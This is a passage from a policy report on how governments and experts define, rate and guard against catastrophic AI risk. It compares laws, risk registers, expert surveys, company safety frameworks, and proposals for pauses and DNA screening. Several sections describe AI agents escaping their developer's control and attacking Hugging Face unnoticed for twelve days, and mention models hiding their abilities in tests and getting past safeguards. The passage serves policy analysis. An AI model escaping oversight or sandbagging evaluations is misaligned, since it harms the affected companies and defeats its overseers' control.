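| Stress tests | Show how firms would cope with a severe shock and restore their services | None, though they can reveal how much banks depend on the developer |
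| Security testing (CBEST) | Uses intelligence about real attackers to test a firm's defences | None |
| Operational resilience standards | Require firms to keep important services running and to set limits on disruption | Indirect, through the bank's contract with the developer |
| Incident reporting | Tells regulators about failures | Mostly indirect, through reports from banks |
| Critical third parties regime | Lets regulators set rules for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system | Direct, if the government designates the developer |

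Resilience standards may be the most useful of these tools when nobody can predict the attack. The FPC is considering whether the most important firms should be able to do a "bare metal rebuild", which means restoring their systems from scratch in an isolated environment. It has also suggested a stand-in facility to provide a minimum service in the meantime. Both would help whether an AI agent, a human criminal or a bad update caused the failure.

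Only the critical third parties regime could put an AI developer directly under financial regulators. Parliament created it in 2023, and the rules followed in November 2024. The FPC said in 2025 that suppliers of AI models might eventually qualify. The Treasury Committee wants the government to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026, according to *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. In July the FPC was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation.

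Designation would help most with outages, because the regime covers services that a company supplies to the financial sector. It would help much less with attacks, because a criminal can use a model that no bank has bought, and the developer of an open-weight model may have no financial customers. Financial regulators therefore can't keep a dangerous model off the market. In November Bailey called for countries, especially China, to work together on testing new models before and after release, but neither the Bank nor the FSB can require developers to take part.

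## How the definitions and risk ratings compare

Official bodies mostly agree that AI could help people carry out biological attacks and cyberattacks. They disagree about which other risks matter and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In the table, "partly" means a risk comes up only in passing or as part of a broader subject, and "no" means it is not one of the body's main concerns.

| Body or document | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation | Spreading failure | Threshold in lives or money |
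|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Gladstone AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| 2022 US Act, behind RAND's assessment | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
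| China's framework 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Five risk levels instead |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | None |
| Bank of England and Financial Stability Board | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | None |

None of the American documents includes manipulation, perhaps partly because a rule against AI persuasion would be hard to separate from a limit on political speech. Spreading failure is mainly a concern of the financial authorities, although the World Internet Conference's report also gives it its own category.

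### Four events under four definitions

The differences are easier to see with particular events. Three of the definitions come from laws: California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the 2022 US Act. The fourth measure is the scale in Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these examples for each score:

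| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials score seven kinds of impact, including disruption to essential services and public outrage, and combine them into one overall rating. An event's place in this table is only part of that rating, but the gap between Britain and California is still large. California could class an attack that killed 51 people as "catastrophic", while Britain would rate its death toll as "moderate".

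The three laws define risks rather than past events. The next table therefore shows whether a foreseeable risk of each imagined event would most likely count, and which words in the laws decide this.

| Event | SB 53 | EU law | 2022 US Act | British scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | No: "more than 50 people" | Probably: "reasonably foreseeable" | No: "global scale" | 0 or 1 for deaths and casualties |
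| A poisoning that injures 60 people | Yes, if the injuries are "serious" | Probably: "specific" | No: "global scale" | 2 for casualties |
| A cyberattack that costs hospitals $1.4 billion in income and kills nobody | Probably not: "property" | Yes, if it affects the EU market | Probably not: "global scale" | 4 for economic cost |
| 100 incidents that cost $50 million each | No: "single incident" | Yes: "at scale" | No: "global scale" | 2 for each, 4 for all together |

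The agents in the Hugging Face breach escaped their developer's control and attacked a company without human oversight. That behaviour fits SB 53 well, but the breach did not cause the harm the law requires. Lawyers could still argue that it made a much worse attack "foreseeable and material", and the developer would then have to include that possibility in its risk assessments. Under EU law, the main dispute would be over the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could say that a model it had not put on sale had no significant impact on the EU market. The Commission could answer that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. The British register focuses on domestic effects, so an attack on an American company might not score at all.

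Suppose someone follows a frontier model's advice to make a toxic chemical, puts it in food and poisons 60 people. If ten have only mild symptoms, the 50 serious injuries are one too few to meet SB 53's definition. Lawyers would also argue about whether contaminated food is a chemical "weapon" and whether the model's help was at an expert's level. EU law covers only risks specific to the most capable models, so a developer could avoid its definition by showing that a much weaker model gives the same recipe. Britain's ratings count people whose mental health suffers as casualties, so a poisoning that frightened a whole town could score higher than 2.

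In the attack on hospitals, lost income may not count as the "damage to, or loss of, property" that *California SB 53* (2025) covers. But an analysis for the California Legislature shows that legislators added an exemption for losses in the value of equity. A lawyer for the state could argue that this exemption would be unnecessary if the law covered only physical things. For the law to apply, the attack would also have to happen without meaningful human oversight.

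The 2022 Act has a second definition that might cover the hospital case. In the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security*, "global catastrophic risk" requires harm to civilisation worldwide, but a "global catastrophic and existential threat" may only need to be able to cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". A lawyer could argue that a hospital network meets this test, and another could reply that the defined term still includes the word "global". On the British scale, the $1.4 billion loss rates a 4, because it is about £1.04 billion at $1.35 to the pound. It would rate a 3 if the pound rose above $1.40.

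The hundred incidents cost $5 billion in total, five times California's threshold, but none comes close to it alone. MultiState reported that an earlier version of SB 53 would have covered damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have included a hundred thefts planned by one group. The final law covers only a "single incident", and a court could reasonably conclude that legislators removed the other words on purpose. A prosecutor might still argue that one group of agents attacking a hundred companies in a weekend is a single incident. EU law handles this case better because it takes into account how widely a harm can spread, though a developer could again argue that weaker models can do the same.

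The worked example shows a weakness in California's approach. A fixed number gives companies certainty, but the law does not account for repetition, and AI is especially good at repeating the same action many times. The EU definition covers more of the harm but gives companies less certainty.

### Refusing to give a number

Like RAND, the British government has not put a number on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Its register scores only "acute" risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. It treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change that can make emergencies more likely. The 2025 edition explains that estimates of probability and impact work less well for chronic risks.

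In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include loss of control. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all risks under review and that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new edition came out on 14 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents and two days before it announced the breach. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still lists AI as a chronic risk.

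UK officials estimate the likelihood and impact of some attacks that AI could make easier. The new edition of the National Risk Register puts the chance of a major cyberattack on data centres at 5% to 25% and rates its impact "moderate", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Attacks on water systems and on the police have the same ratings. Officials can use these ratings to plan for the damage, but not to work out how much of the risk comes from AI or whether rules for AI developers would reduce it.

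### The survey of 64 experts in Australia

Other researchers have asked experts for the missing numbers. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article on the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a survey that applied the British method to AI in Australia. Sixty-four experts in AI and governance assessed five threats:

- unreliable agents, which invent information or do their work badly
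- agents that exceed their authority or pursue other goals
- misuse of open-weight models
- easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as making weapons
- loss of control by an AI laboratory.

The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs. Their top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which they gave a likelihood of 40% to 50%. If it happened, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year in Australia. They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10% to 20%. Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the threat, called the government's current measures inadequate.

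"Moderate" harm began at ten deaths in the survey, while the British register uses that word for 41 to 200 deaths. The 40% to 50% figure therefore includes events much smaller than the ones the experts thought most likely.

Comparisons with British risks also have to account for different time periods. The register estimates the likelihood of accidents over five years but of deliberate attacks over two. If the chance stays constant from year to year, 40% to 50% over five years equals about 18% to 24% over two. The experts' top threat would then fall in the second-highest British band, because the highest starts at 25%.

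The comparison is fairer for loss of control, because the British window for accidents is also five years. On that basis, The Strategist calls loss of control comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. But only the pandemic estimate can be based on records of past cases. AI specialists may also be more worried than other careful forecasters. In the pilot study on AI progress that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, specialists gave rapid acceleration more than twice the probability that generalist forecasters did.

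The survey is good evidence that informed people consider these threats serious and think Australia is badly prepared. The percentages themselves are rough opinions.

### Harvard's pre-mortem

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism in October 2026, in which they assumed that a disaster had already happened and worked out how it came about. They used much the same threshold for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53.

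Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, described the findings in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The researchers expect a large attack to come through either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight one. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and Casper said anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face from which users have already removed the safeguards.

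Casper also expected open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open models have usually been about six months behind. The British institute's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag supports this. He was less certain about biological and chemical attacks, which have less public research, but he mentioned an attack in India in which people had consulted models about poisons such as ricin.

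Casper said that "something's eventually going to happen" and that there were credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now". This warning about timing doesn't include a probability, and a pre-mortem can't provide one because it starts by assuming the attack happens. A pre-mortem is better for finding weak points, and this one's conclusion about open-weight models is more useful to officials than its rough timing for an attack.

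### Putting a price on events that have never happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenarios with numerical estimates, drawing on terrorism insurance. In a 2024 exercise, the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such bomb had ever exploded there, but insurers could check which buildings and workers they covered.

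For AI, the method would work in three steps:

1. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including the causes and what might have limited the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often each event would happen and what it would cost.
3. Officials combine the estimates, and the process starts again with new stories.

The mathematics in its simplest form comes from insurance. The total loss over a period of *t* years is

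X(t) = Z<sub>1</sub> + Z<sub>2</sub> + … + Z<sub>N(t)</sub>

where N(t) is the number of events in that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. Suppose underwriters decide that the attack on hospitals would happen once in 50 years on average and cost $1.4 billion each time. The expected loss is $28 million a year. The chance of at least one attack in five years is about 10%. Officials could compare those figures with the cost of better defences.

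Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies only on history gives the second group no weight. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group into the second, where underwriters can price them. It also lets officials reject implausible scenarios, because a frightening one may turn out to need several unlikely steps.

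Separating the writers from the underwriters is probably the best part of the proposal. A detailed story feels more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely, and people who have spent weeks on a story are poorly placed to judge it. The comparison with the bomb only partly holds, though. Insurers can estimate the loss because they know a lot about explosions and contamination, but they have no special knowledge of how often an AI-assisted attack would succeed, which is harder to estimate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

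### The case for scepticism

Many researchers think official bodies have exaggerated the danger. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because a new ability in a laboratory has to become a product and organisations then have to change how they work. These steps take longest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals, because people there demand proof that a system is reliable.

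Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They doubt that training a model to be safe will do much against misuse, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. Better defences lie outside the model, for example in email filters and secure software. They want governments to make society more resilient, which helps whether or not the worst fears are right. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies could create new weak points.

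A related objection is that officials should count only the risk AI adds to existing tools. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams posing as terrorists planned biological attacks, and access to a language model made little difference. Models have improved greatly since then, but the trial with 153 novices also found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026, expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It predicts that terrorists will use commercial and open-source tools as these become common, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. It also quotes a complaint that many claims rely on "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use".

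Sceptics can add that, despite years of warnings, nobody has yet recorded an AI catastrophe that meets California's definition. If survey percentages are only opinions, a government that acts on them may spend money on a danger that does not exist and delay useful medicines or software.

### Replies, and what the incidents of 2026 change

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. Even if catastrophes happened at an average rate of one every 16 months, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The record can't rule out a rate that any government would find intolerable, and it is even weaker evidence about models that are only a few months old.

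Slow adoption is also less reassuring than it seems, because criminals don't need the approvals that may take a hospital years. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested by their developer, so the long wait before AI systems reach customers offered no protection.

The demand for evidence of added risk is fair, but in cybersecurity there is now enough evidence that it is no longer reasonable to call AI-driven hacking speculative. Models have found software flaws and completed simulated attacks, and according to Harvard Gazette, agents from four American developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026.

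The incidents have less effect on the argument about loss of control. They disprove the claim that such behaviour happens only in artificial experiments. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI neglected basic security and that people stopped the agents once they noticed them, roughly as one would expect with a normal technology and careless owners. That reply is strong as long as people notice in time, but OpenAI took twelve days to notice.

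The incidents change the assessment of biological weapons risk very little, because none of them shows that a novice can now do the laboratory work. The best public trial used models that are more than a year old, so a new trial with current models would answer the sceptics better than another survey of experts.

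## How the proposed safeguards compare

Governments and their advisers have proposed safeguards for every stage of a model's development and use, but most of the binding duties apply around the time of release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before release, while OpenAI was still testing them. Lawmakers give less attention to measures outside the developers' control, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA, although these still work after a dangerous model is freely available.

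### From training to society at large

| When it acts | Safeguards | Main supporters | Existing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Licences, filtered training data, power to pause high-risk training | Gladstone AI, China's framework, the Commons committee | EU: developers notify the Commission of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Internal deployment | Monitoring, isolated test environments | White House accord, the Commons committee | California: large developers send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
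| Before release | Dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testing | EU Code, California's 2025 experts, World Internet Conference report | EU: evaluation and risk reduction; California: a public framework and a report on each new model |
| After release | Incident reports, withdrawal of a model | California's 2025 experts, the Commons committee | EU and California: reports of serious incidents |
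| In society at large | DNA screening, faster software repairs, emergency plans | Bank of England, Financial Stability Board, America's AI Action Plan | Britain: resilience standards for financial firms; US: DNA screening for federally funded research |

Gladstone's licences and compute cap remain untried. The case for filtering training data is stronger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes careful selection of this data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after release.

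A company's internal monitoring can detect problems, but staff then have to act on them. Two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a suspicious test run, but they let the run continue.

Testing before release has helped developers improve their safeguards, though Britain's AI Security Institute still got past the protections of every system it tried. It is too early to tell whether requiring developers to report incidents prevents them. The European Commission has already learned of some incidents from the press.

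### The arithmetic of defence in depth

Since no single safeguard is reliable, most of these bodies recommend defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one failure does not lead to harm. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the answers and monitors accounts for misuse. Each of these safeguards misses 10% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

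0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Out of 10,000 attempts, 10 would succeed. If the three safeguards always miss the same attempts, 1,000 would succeed, and the second and third safeguards would add nothing.

Even a partial overlap in what the safeguards miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose 5% of attempts use a trick that defeats all three safeguards, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts overall, but about 501 of the 10,000 attempts now succeed, 50 times as many as if all the failures were independent.

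Nobody has published a good measurement of this overlap for frontier models, but there are reasons to expect a lot of it. A company may build its filter from a model similar to the one the filter protects, so a request disguised as legitimate research can fool both. Casper and Mindermann report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which could give the overseer the same blind spots as the system it monitors. A single decision can also remove several layers at once. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids both the developer's filters and its account monitoring.

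Attackers can also try again. With a 0.1% chance of success each time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking an account after a few suspicious requests may therefore help more than slightly improving the filter.

The best combinations use safeguards that fail for different reasons. For example, a prompt may get past both a model's training and its filter, but it has no effect on whether a DNA supplier accepts an order.

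### What developers' own plans promise

Many of these layers depend on what a company promises in its frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, analyses them, reduces them and decides who is responsible.

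Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low and the standard is demanding, but a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit, which is routine in banking. Most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, so one company's lower standards could give others a reason to lower theirs.

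Stelling and colleagues scored only what the plans contain. A company may be more careful than its plan suggests, or may ignore the plan. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which had also helped write the plan of G42, the company that came third.

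In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends rough plans by comparing them to an early version of a product, which a company releases, tests in practice and improves. Rigorous research could take decades, so he thinks critics should look at how often companies revise their plans and whether they resolve the open questions. The argument is good if the revisions make the plans stronger, but Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. California's law may encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework and a vague promise is harder to break.

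Some of the gaps come from missing knowledge, others from a failure to use what people already know. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a list led from Oxford, make this distinction at each of five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. They sort the problems into three classes:

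- Scientists do not agree on an answer.
- AI practice conflicts with established risk management. Safety standards begin with a product's intended use, for example, which is hard to specify for a model that can do almost any office task.
- People agree on what to do, but companies do not do it.

The missing internal audits seem to be the third kind, and a regulator could require them now. Safeguards against loss of control are closer to the first kind. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described research they hoped to do, and a regulator can't require methods that don't exist.

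### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is an attempt to agree on what that research should be. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its four areas are assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and societal resilience. The organisers made resilience a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

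A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, in three groups:

- Design: give an agent only the access it needs (least privilege), make its actions traceable to it (traceable identity), and keep records that others can check (auditability).
- Testing and deployment: test the agent before use (validated deployment), prepare it for attackers (adversarial resilience), and check how it behaves among other agents (multi-agent stability).
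- Operation: monitor it while it runs (runtime assurance), make sure people can stop it (interruptibility) and understand what it is doing (legibility), and keep people in charge (human oversight).

OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 fell short of several of these principles. For example, many agents shared one credential, which made their actions harder to trace. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They add that some of the principles are more mature than others, and that work on groups of agents is still at the research stage. This gap is serious because about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

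Agreement between American and Chinese companies is encouraging, but agreeing that a question needs research commits a company to very little. The Singapore report, the Oxford list and the scoring of company plans are not independent confirmation of one another, because Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI contributed to all three.

### Limits on open-weight release

The case for limiting open-weight releases is that nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Gladstone wanted the authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful models, while the Commons committee asked for stronger safeguards on releases that nobody can undo. The Trump administration has supported open models.

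Opponents of a ban argue that researchers need open models to study safety, that businesses can adapt them to their own needs, and that a ban would leave a few companies in control of the technology. A ban in one country would also do little about models released elsewhere. If Britain banned the release of a dangerous model, a British criminal could still download a similar one from a Chinese developer.

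A narrower rule would address the first group of objections. Before publishing a model, the developer would retrain it for harmful tasks, as an attacker might, and withhold the weights only if the retrained model crossed a capability threshold. Most models would pass, so researchers and businesses would lose little. The developer could also filter the training data or use "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. But researchers are still trying to make unlearning withstand later retraining, so a regulator should not accept unlearning as sufficient protection.

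The rule is easier to justify for biology than for hacking. Small companies can use an open model to find flaws in their own software, but very few people need a freely available model that can help make a pathogen more dangerous. The rule would not solve the problem of foreign releases, but governments can at least use the gap of 3 to 12 months to prepare for them.

### A public power to stop training or release

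The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Gladstone, the Commons committee and California's new expert panel have proposed powers that would extend further into a company's operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported such powers in an essay on 30 November 2026, writing that the government should be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

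This was one of five principles in the essay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The others would require risk assessments when training or internal use begins, give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, impose a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one, and make permission to continue depend on safety standards that rise with a model's abilities.

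The main objection is that officials would have to make these decisions with poor evidence. A model may hide its abilities in a test, and experts disagree about what the results mean. An official could block a useful medical model by mistake, or a president could use the power against a company he dislikes. In answer, Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help against abuse but would not improve the evidence. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no specific thresholds.

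Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, agrees that contested judgements are unavoidable. He still prefers to give a public authority the power to stop AI companies from going ahead, because the alternative is to trust the companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that liability law isn't enough on its own.

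A mistaken delay is also easier to reverse than a mistaken release. Officials can approve a delayed model a month later, but they cannot recall released weights that help someone start an epidemic. This favours giving officials a power to delay, with a short deadline for giving reasons and a right of appeal.

But officials can only stop what they know about, so a duty to report near misses would have to come first. Before the Hugging Face attack, even OpenAI's incident managers did not know how serious the warning signs were, and a regulator would probably have known nothing about them.

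### Pauses and agreed pacing

"Pacing" means slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter on pacing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September and proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, a pace agreed between industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety while export controls stayed in place.

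The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The US and Chinese governments gave little encouragement. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

A company can withdraw a safety promise it made on its own, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei now argues that self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

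The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both slowed some of their work. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

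Lifland's forecasting model suggests a much smaller effect. It predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The company's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would cause a delay of about two months. These figures are very uncertain, but they rest on the sound reasoning that a pause has little effect if a company can do other useful work in the meantime.

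Outsiders also can't check the pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. It concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A company can also delay one training run and still speed up overall. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

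An agreement between companies could reduce the fear of falling behind, if antitrust law allowed it. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that an agreed pause could count as a restriction on output. Joint safety tests and shared incident reports should be easier to defend, since they do not limit what anyone sells. Official guidance could clarify which kinds of cooperation are legally safe.

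The companies would also need something to measure. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). One measure they suggested is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Calculating it takes little computation, but a model that predicts text well may be safe or dangerous depending on its training and the tools it can use.

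The most serious disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks safety research will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and wants a pause now followed by negotiations with Beijing. No existing evidence settles this, but a legal waiting period makes sense on either view, as long as independent evaluators can confirm that companies observe it and an agency can extend it.

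### Protection that does not depend on developers

Someone building a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy DNA. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that extending the American policy beyond federally funded science would require action by Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

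*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes targets for 2030, including that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have about a 72% chance of being caught. An attacker who tried three suppliers would have a 63% chance of getting at least one order through, unless the others were warned after the first refusal. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would order from one of them, so the targets also include keeping that information uncertain.

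AI may weaken screening, because a check against a list of known pathogens could miss a virus that AI designed from scratch. Suppliers will therefore need tools that predict what a sequence does. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) recommends a layered strategy against such risks.

AI finds more software flaws than people can fix. Casper and Mindermann report that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A team that can repair 30 flaws a month but receives 330 would add 300 to its backlog every month. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, but a hospital or a volunteer software project has far fewer staff. Public money for repairs would probably do more good than another tool for finding flaws.

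Emergency planning is based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. A hospital can keep essential records offline, practise working on paper and agree in advance where to send urgent patients. One fair objection is that hospitals and councils then pay for a danger AI companies helped to create. But much of the spending is useful anyway, because the same plans work for failures unrelated to AI.
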